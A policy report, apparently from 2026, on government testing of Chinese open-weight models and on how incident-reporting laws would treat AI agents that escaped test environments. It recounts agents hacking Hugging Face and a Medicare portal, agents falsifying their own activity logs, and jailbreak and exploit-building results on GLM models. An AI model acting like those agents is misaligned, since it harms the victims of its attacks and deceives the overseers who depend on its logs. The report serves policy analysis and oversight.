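The US institute also published three assessments of its own in 2026, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The first is dated 1 May, when the institute was called CAISI. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. It did much worse on tests that developers could not have prepared for. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles. The institute committed to its tests before seeing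 the results, which makes it less likely that officials chose them to make a Chinese model look weak.

The institute also combines scores on a common scale, on which a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A buyer might still prefer DeepSeek's model for its price. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

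The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the most detailed, at 21 pages. It gives these scores for three skills. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% | 61% |
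| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% | 80% |

The institute judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, while the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The findings on safeguards are more useful than the ranking. The institute gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But the model never refused when the institute asked it to build working attacks for ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker would therefore only need to avoid stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though the institute measured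 only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

Some results favoured the Chinese model. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks got it to follow malicious instructions hidden in an email or document. It also resisted the institute's own tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Test results clearly changed this release, but they were the company's own.

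The US institute published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report this finding in an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They also report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never succeeded against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, which is a reason for some caution about that comparison.

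Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no such commercial interest, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, two months after the model's weights became public. The evaluation found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Release | Publication of the American or joint assessment |
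|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights planned by 27 July | 23 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026; weights two weeks later | 17 September 2026 |

Only the Kimi K3 assessment came out before a developer took an irreversible step. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Officials who want a public finding to affect an open-weight release therefore have to publish it before the weights are out, and the GLM-5.2 assessment took nine days to publish after it was complete.

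### Why Chinese models get fuller public reports

The US institute publishes more about foreign open-weight models than about American ones. Since September 2025 it has issued assessments of several DeepSeek models, two Kimi models and two GLM models, but none devoted to an American model. The British institute has published reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as well as on Chinese systems.

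The US institute's mission to examine adversaries' models explains part of this. Its first DeepSeek report, in 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The institute found that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption and posed risks to national security, according to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*. Its later report on Kimi K2 Thinking included a chart, which NIST published, with a "CCP alignment score" measuring agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Such reports promote American products as well as warning buyers.

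Access is another reason. The institute downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no agreement with Z.ai and had no commercial secrets to protect. The institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer cooperates. Defenders also need information more urgently when anyone can download a model and strip its safeguards.

But the US institute's mission also covers American systems, and it has published no standalone report on American models that have been on sale for months. Neither access nor urgency explains this. Britain also depends on voluntary access, and it publishes such reports. The reported order to the US institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models would better explain the difference, but not why its reports on Chinese models continued.

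The institute has published some of its results for American models. Its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, included scores for Claude Mythos Preview to show how far GLM-5.2 lagged. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and the model scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The report does not disclose what officials told Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

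### Purchasing, trend reports and security warnings

The institute's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration supports evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try and use AI models. In principle, a poor result could matter more here than in any other American use of testing, because the government can decline to buy the model. But neither agency has publicly linked a purchase, a rejection or a contract condition to a result from the institute. The absence of a Chinese model from the platform would not show that test results had influenced the decision, because agencies could have many other reasons for leaving it off, including its price and country of origin.

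NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which scores models on withheld data, could serve a wider group of buyers. It grades performance only in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026), so it would help a buyer whose needs match one of them. The grades don't measure danger, and no public evidence links them to a purchase or a product change.

Britain has a different way to publish results without embarrassing individual companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. One chart plots average scores on autonomy tasks, including tasks in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, against each model's release date. Other chapters cover safeguards, loss of control and open-source models. The report is useful to a minister who needs to know how fast a danger is growing, but of little use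 for judging whether a particular company should have released a particular model. No one has publicly credited it with changing a release.

Governments also use test results as warnings. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use advanced models. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If a closed model can break into a type of system today, criminals may be able to download a model that does the same within about half a year, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. Other parts of the British government have been preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", in which AI finds flaws faster than organisations are used to fixing them.

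Foreign governments also use the British results. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from UK AISI after it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Published results are particularly valuable to countries that have no testers or agreements. It is unknown whether any of these warnings led an agency or hospital to fix a system sooner, since organisations rarely announce why they repaired a flaw.

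### Confidential testing and public accountability

Supporters of confidential testing argue that it gets officials better access. Because testing is voluntary, a company that expected bad headlines might send a weaker version of its model, limit the tests or stop cooperating. It might also be less frank about problems it had already found. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that combining the government's expertise with the company's experience helps them both manage risks "in ways that build public trust".

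Publishing test results can also create a security risk because, until the developer fixes the flaw, a report that explains how testers got past a safeguard shows attackers how to do the same. Software companies have long asked researchers to report flaws privately first for this reason, and the ChatGPT Agent case fits that practice well.

Critics reply that unpublished results can't support public accountability. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful of assessments of particular models. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest found anything serious, whether the developers acted on it, or whether political staff softened the conclusions. Congress has the same problem when it decides the institute's funding. Microsoft's point about public trust is weak here, because people have little reason to trust a process whose results they never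 see.

British experience is evidence against the claim that governments lose access to models if they publish test results. UK AISI has published unflattering findings about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic still let it test Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. Companies may tolerate this because they have a say in what is published, or because they would fear an American report more. But the British reports show that a tester who relies on voluntary access can publicly criticise a named model and still be given access again.

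The institute could publish much of what the public needs to hold officials and companies to account without helping an attacker. It could disclose which model version it tested and when, whether it found a serious problem, and whether it confirmed the fix, while keeping the attack secret. Since March 2026, it has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. That could make companies more willing to share sensitive material with testers, but officials would still have to choose to publish the findings.

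## What counts as an incident that must be reported

In California, frontier developers must report an incident only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materializes, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York will use the same definition from January 2027. EU law also counts serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Voluntary US federal guidance defines incidents more broadly and doesn't require harm. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal and an American company, and neither event clearly met a binding definition.

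### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
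3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the fourth kind requires no harm. The second presumably requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Under the first, if a thief copied the weights of the world's best hacking model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was physically hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

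*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) includes "loss of property" in the third kind of incident. Neither statute does, so if a company lost control of a model and this caused $10 million of property damage but no injuries, the company would not have to report it on that ground.

Both laws cover unreleased models and events inside the developer's own systems, and the official reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the laws cover a model still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that. If a model escapes when the run has reached 8 × 10^25 operations, the company could argue that it doesn't yet have a frontier model.

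California developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

New York kept the 24-hour rule and shortened the other deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, compared with $1 million in California.

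### Serious incidents in the EU, and the OECD's hazards

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

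Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an attack that is still spreading is more urgent than harm that has already happened. Signatories must report an incident even if they only think it reasonably likely that their model caused the harm.

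Cybersecurity breaches aren't on the Act's list, so a developer could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also leads to one of the four listed results. The Commission could reply that cybersecurity breaches have their own category in the Code, which would be redundant if they also had to fit another category.

The Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run according to the Commission's guidelines. On that view, the Code also covers unreleased models and internal events. Whether the Act itself covers them is disputed.

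The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An agent's escape from its test environment is a hazard if the agent is caught before it reaches anyone else, and an incident if it damages another company's systems. The definitions are meant to help collect comparable information and impose no duty on developers, so the OECD can include hazards without overwhelming a regulator with mandatory reports.

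| Definition | Is actual harm required? | Unreleased models? | Events inside the developer's systems? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Yes | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Yes | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| EU, serious incident | Yes, but a breach of rights law is enough | Yes under the Code; disputed under the Act | Yes under the Code; disputed under the Act | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
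| OECD, incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| OECD, hazard | No | Yes | Yes | None |

The deadlines also begin at different moments. Suppose an agent interferes with a hospital's records in early June and a patient is seriously injured as a result, but nobody else is in danger. On 10 June an engineer at the developer connects the injury to the developer's model. On 1 July the developer's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

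In New York, the report would be due by 13 June, because the engineer's finding is enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Code's deadline would be 25 June, or 12 June if the event also caused serious and irreversible disruption to the hospital as critical infrastructure. California's deadline would be 25 June if the engineer's finding counts as discovering the incident, and 16 July if only the lawyers' does. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company in California gains time by investigating slowly.

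### The US guidance

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing plans for responding to emergencies and cyberattacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented that goal at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, along with plans to treat attacks on AI systems separately from misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, NIST IR 8621, on 2 November.

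NIST IR 8621 records what participants thought of current practice and where they saw gaps. It identifies further work for NIST, including updating SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clear responsibilities matter for reporting because, if a bank's AI agent enters another company's database, the bank, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model may each assume that one of the others will tell the authorities.

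In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice, with ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices are mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
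| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents. |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and tighten it, before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The first practice includes giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a quick way to stop them. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Under the second practice, developers should run drills and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, since a victim may notice strange activity before the developer does.

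The guidance is about "SI control incidents", meaning significant uninstructed actions that get past the operator's controls. The agencies add near-misses, which present a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These resemble the OECD's hazards, except that the danger is a loss of control rather than harm.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker as well as those directed by the operator. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them and steals a customer database, the theft is a cybersecurity incident but not primarily a control incident. If the agent stole the same database on its own initiative, the theft would be both kinds of incident. The result for customers is the same, but the distinction helps engineers because the two cases need different repairs.

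Developers must still decide how serious an incident is. The agencies tell them to set severity criteria but leave common severity scores for future work. Until those scores exist, one developer may treat an escaped agent as a major incident while another logs it as routine.

The guidance could gain legal force through state law. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards, but would violate state law if it failed to meet the document's standards. In New York, a developer that chose this option would also have to send the state copies of its federal reports, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

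### The Hugging Face break-in

An investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes the break-in as the country's first disclosed AI cyberattack. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

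The first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because there are no reports of deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but that is not enough without an injury.

The fourth kind of incident comes much closer to applying. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The law makes an exception only for an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. This is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

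The remaining question is whether the incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without instructions, which is good evidence that a more damaging attack could happen, and SB 53 counts unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could occur. But the agents were apparently trying to do well on a test, and an attack on one company falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The state's reading is defensible, but Snow gave it about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on the logs, after which there was a reasonable case for reconsidering the question. A duty to report would also depend on whether OpenAI had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations.

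A report would have helped establish when OpenAI first knew of the problem. The company had detected irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had responded. Under SB 53, the state could have received a report within 15 days of discovery, though the law requires only a short description of the event and why it qualifies.

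State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right, although officials could have had much the same argument over the word "demonstrably".

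*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request to the break-in. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy, so a definition that excludes such an instructive event defeats much of the law's purpose.

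California had other ways to obtain information. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The state sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. An investigation can go deeper than an incident report, but this one began about two months after the event, and only because the public already knew about it.

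In Europe, whether the break-in had to be reported depends on the damage it did. If the agents exposed the personal data of Hugging Face's European users, the break-in may have led to a breach of data protection law, which would make it a serious incident because that law protects a fundamental right. Serious harm to the company's property would also qualify. Otherwise, the break-in was a serious incident only if the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches extends the Act's definition.

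### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia has no equivalent of SB 53. Its privacy law requires organisations to report data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm, but only if they hold the data. The Medicare authorities could not report a breach they had not noticed, and OpenAI, which was responsible for the agent, didn't hold the records. Even if the authorities had known, minor effects might not have counted as serious harm. Data protection laws are generally written for criminal attackers who won't come forward, so they place the duty on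 the victim. An AI developer is a much better source of information because it can be identified and has logs.

California's SB 53 covers events abroad because it does not require the harm to occur in the state. But the breach injured nobody, so it was reportable only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If it had not, the three-month delay in telling a foreign government did not violate SB 53.

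The EU's definition does not fit well either, because a breach of Australians' privacy is unlikely to violate EU law on fundamental rights, and minor effects are hard to call serious harm. Under the OECD's definitions, though, the breach was an incident if it violated Australian privacy law, and at least a hazard if it did not.

| Source | Hugging Face | Medicare | Wording on which the answer depends |
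|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable because of the falsified logs | No, unless the agent deceived OpenAI | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | The same |
| EU AI Act and Code | Possibly | Probably not | "Serious"; the status of cybersecurity breaches; the research exemption |
| Federal practices, had they existed | Yes, as a control incident | Yes, if nobody directed the agent to enter the portal | "Uninstructed" and "significant" |

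Of the definitions, the federal one most clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its agents to attack targets in a test, but not a real company, so the attack was uninstructed. To follow the guidance, OpenAI would have had to contact Hugging Face, notify the government and publish an account, but it could have declined to do any of this without penalty.

### The Commission's investigations and the research exemption

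The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). At least one event happened inside the EU, where agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

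Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such testing, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. On their reading, if the agents ran on an unreleased model in a laboratory test, the developer had no duty under the Act to contain them or to report what they did.

The same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, but this may not cover agents that escape containment and reach a real company's servers. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its agents on Hugging Face. A company could therefore claim the exemption because its containment failed, which is an awkward result but a possible reading of the Act.

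A better reply is that Article 55 requires companies that already sell models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A recital also mentions serious incidents caused by development. The Commission's guidelines treat later training of a model, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. If the agents ran on a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, the exemption probably doesn't help the company. The lawyers' argument is stronger for an entirely new, unreleased model.

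The Commission can also investigate whether the two companies' containment and cybersecurity were adequate, without proving that either company failed to report a serious incident. Timing may limit any fine, because the known events took place between May and July and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. A company that still owed the Commission a report after that date would be in a weaker position than one whose only failure was in the test.

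## What officials could do with common definitions

Governments could agree on the words they use for AI risks, how they measure a danger, the threshold at which it becomes serious, and what a developer must then do. Common words would help officials pool incident data. Common measurements would let them compare developers and accept one another's tests, and a common threshold would give every developer the same trigger for notifying governments. Even then, two governments could respond to the same notice differently. Agreement on one of these does not bring agreement on the next, and most current voluntary efforts could produce only common words and measurements.

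### Words, measurements, thresholds and responses

Suppose officials in several countries agree that "uplift" means how many percentage points higher novices' success rate is with AI than with internet search alone. An official who reads two company reports then knows that both describe the same quantity. But if one company gave science graduates a week and the other gave doctoral students an afternoon, the official still can't tell which model is more dangerous.

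A common measurement would fix the task, the participants, the time and the marking. If one model added 8 points under those conditions and its rival added 12, officials could rank the two. A government that trusted the laboratory would not need to repeat the test, which could save a lot of time. Participants in the Boston laboratory trial of novices spent about 22,600 hours on it, so four governments that each ran their own version would need about 90,000 participant hours.

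Chemical regulators already share results in this way. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed methods and laboratory practices. Each country still decides whether to restrict a chemical.

The same would be true of AI without a common threshold. If one government requires notice of any model that adds at least 5 points and another sets the threshold at 10, the developer of the 8-point model has to notify only the first. If both choose 10, the developer of the 12-point model has to notify both, but one may then delay the release while the other only files the notice. Lee Tiedrich similarly writes in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) that even with mature evaluations, some jurisdictions may make them mandatory and others voluntary.

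Pooling incident data across countries depends mostly on shared definitions. Australian officials might file the Medicare breach as a privacy matter, and Americans might file the Hugging Face break-in as hacking. Anyone searching the two databases for agents that acted without instructions would then find neither incident. Totals also depend on whether each country counts near-misses. If two countries each have 5 escapes that did damage and 40 that engineers caught in time, but only one counts near-misses, that country reports 45 and the other reports 5.

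Governments and companies have not taken the four in order. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks tolerable, but each set its own threshold. California and New York share a casualty threshold but have no common test for whether a model could reach it. Without a defined stopping point or a test that can measure casualties in advance, the companies' promise and the states' threshold are both hard to enforce.

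### The argument for common definitions

The case for common definitions has five premises:

1. Models from different developers can create the same danger.
2. Officials cannot reliably compare what developers report about that danger.
3. Common definitions would make the reports comparable.
4. Officials who could compare them would make better decisions.
5. The better decisions would be worth more than the effort of reaching agreement and the damage from any mistakes in the definitions.

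The first two are well supported. Several American and Chinese models can now attack company networks, and their developers describe the danger using different baselines and sizes of harm.

The third is true only if "definitions" includes measurements. The US institute's own report and its joint report with UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 different scores on ExploitBench, so results aren't necessarily comparable just because the tests share a name.

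The fourth premise depends on what officials are allowed to do. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, the British and American institutes learned that the model could attack a weakly defended network, but they could not have stopped the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The list also includes the lack of any power to demand access or halt a deployment. Filling only the first gap would let ministers describe a danger precisely, but they would still have to rely on the company to cooperate voluntarily.

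There is very little evidence for or against the fifth premise. Lane's 2026 report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals. Lane's 2024 draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, adds that most standards bodies don't track a standard's effects after they finish it. Simply comparing companies that adopt a standard with companies that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it. Lane also warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out.

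The argument for common definitions is much stronger for words and measurements than for thresholds. If every government adopts the same badly chosen threshold, they will all miss the same model, whereas a badly chosen word causes confusion until someone corrects it. The EU's compute threshold currently covers some highly capable models that California's doesn't, and merging the two at California's higher figure would have left those models uncovered. Setting a threshold also involves a political choice about how much risk to accept. The British committee wants the government to make that choice, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for it.

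*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without agreed standards "nothing else works", because regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts can't easily decide who is liable. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

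This would settle all four matters at once, at least in the United States. But "nothing else works" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent without a hazard scale after government testers found flaws in it. The proposal is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because staff can weigh the radioactive material in a building, while estimates of a model's danger depend on how hard the testers tried, which tools they gave it and whether its safeguards held. An agency would therefore have to agree on measurements before it could assign levels, and six months is very little time to do that.

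### A crosswalk between two companies and one law

A crosswalk is a table that maps the terms of one framework onto those of another. Officials can make one without anyone's agreement, so it is the easiest substitute for a common definition. The one below covers help with weapons. The OpenAI wording describes the second of its three risk tiers and comes from the document it wrote for the EU and California. The Anthropic wording comes from the policy the company replaced in February 2026, and the third column comes from the California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk.

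| | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Anthropic, until February 2026 | SB 53 | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Two kinds of weapon, and all new ones, in OpenAI's tier |
| People helped | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Anyone | Help to experts |
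| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Significantly help" | "Expert-level assistance" | Unknown, since nobody has put figures on the words |
| Stage | Creating the threat | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Creating or releasing the weapon | Help with release alone |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None stated | Excludes similar public information, unless it came from another foundation model | The date |
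| Harm | No figure in the tier | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The figures |
| Consequence | Safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level | A fixed package of protections against misuse and theft | Duties to assess, publish and report | Any shared action |

The companies' descriptions of the people helped are close enough to treat as equivalent, but little else in the table is. For example, a model might be unable to help a novice but able to show an experienced chemist how to release a known nerve agent far more effectively. If that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, it may be a catastrophic risk under California law, which sets no upper limit on the user's skill. The model wouldn't reach OpenAI's Tier 2, which covers help for novices, or Tier 3, which covers new threats and models that do the whole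 job themselves. Tier 1 includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts". An official who used the table to equate Tier 2 with catastrophic risk would therefore classify this model as safe.

OpenAI's own translation of the legal terms also loses part of California's definition. The company uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and its definition includes incidents with "greater than 50 fatalities". California also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would pass the state's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's list of harms is open-ended, and its summary can't change the law, so the company would still have to treat a foreseeable attack of that kind as a catastrophic risk. But an employee who relied on the summary could misclassify it.

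A crosswalk also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and its current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Every column therefore needs a version and a date. The crosswalk also needs an entry for "no equivalent", because filling every cell with a match would hide the cases that officials should ask about.

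### Two precedents from computer security

NIST has spent seven years developing a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), with staff of the research organisation MITRE. NIST replaced it with a new draft in 2023. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues then produced an edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), with a co-author from the US AI Safety Institute. NIST released the latest draft, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents.

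The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when it happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, an attacker could make an agent leak files by corrupting its model's training data, or by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read later. The first attack happens during training and the second during use, and they need different defences. If two companies record their incidents with these terms, an agency can count how often each kind of attack succeeds.

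NIST intends the document to establish "a common language" that later standards can use, and it could do that well. But a name for an attack doesn't indicate how much damage the attack does or when a developer should report it, and no company has to use the terms. Repeated revisions let NIST add agents, which hardly anyone used in 2019, but an agency that wants to compare incidents over several years has to translate between editions. The 2026 draft also uses "SI" where the 2025 edition has "AI".

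Software security has had a common measurement since 2005. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into the score. A score of 7 or higher but below 9 is "high", and a score of 9 or higher is "critical".

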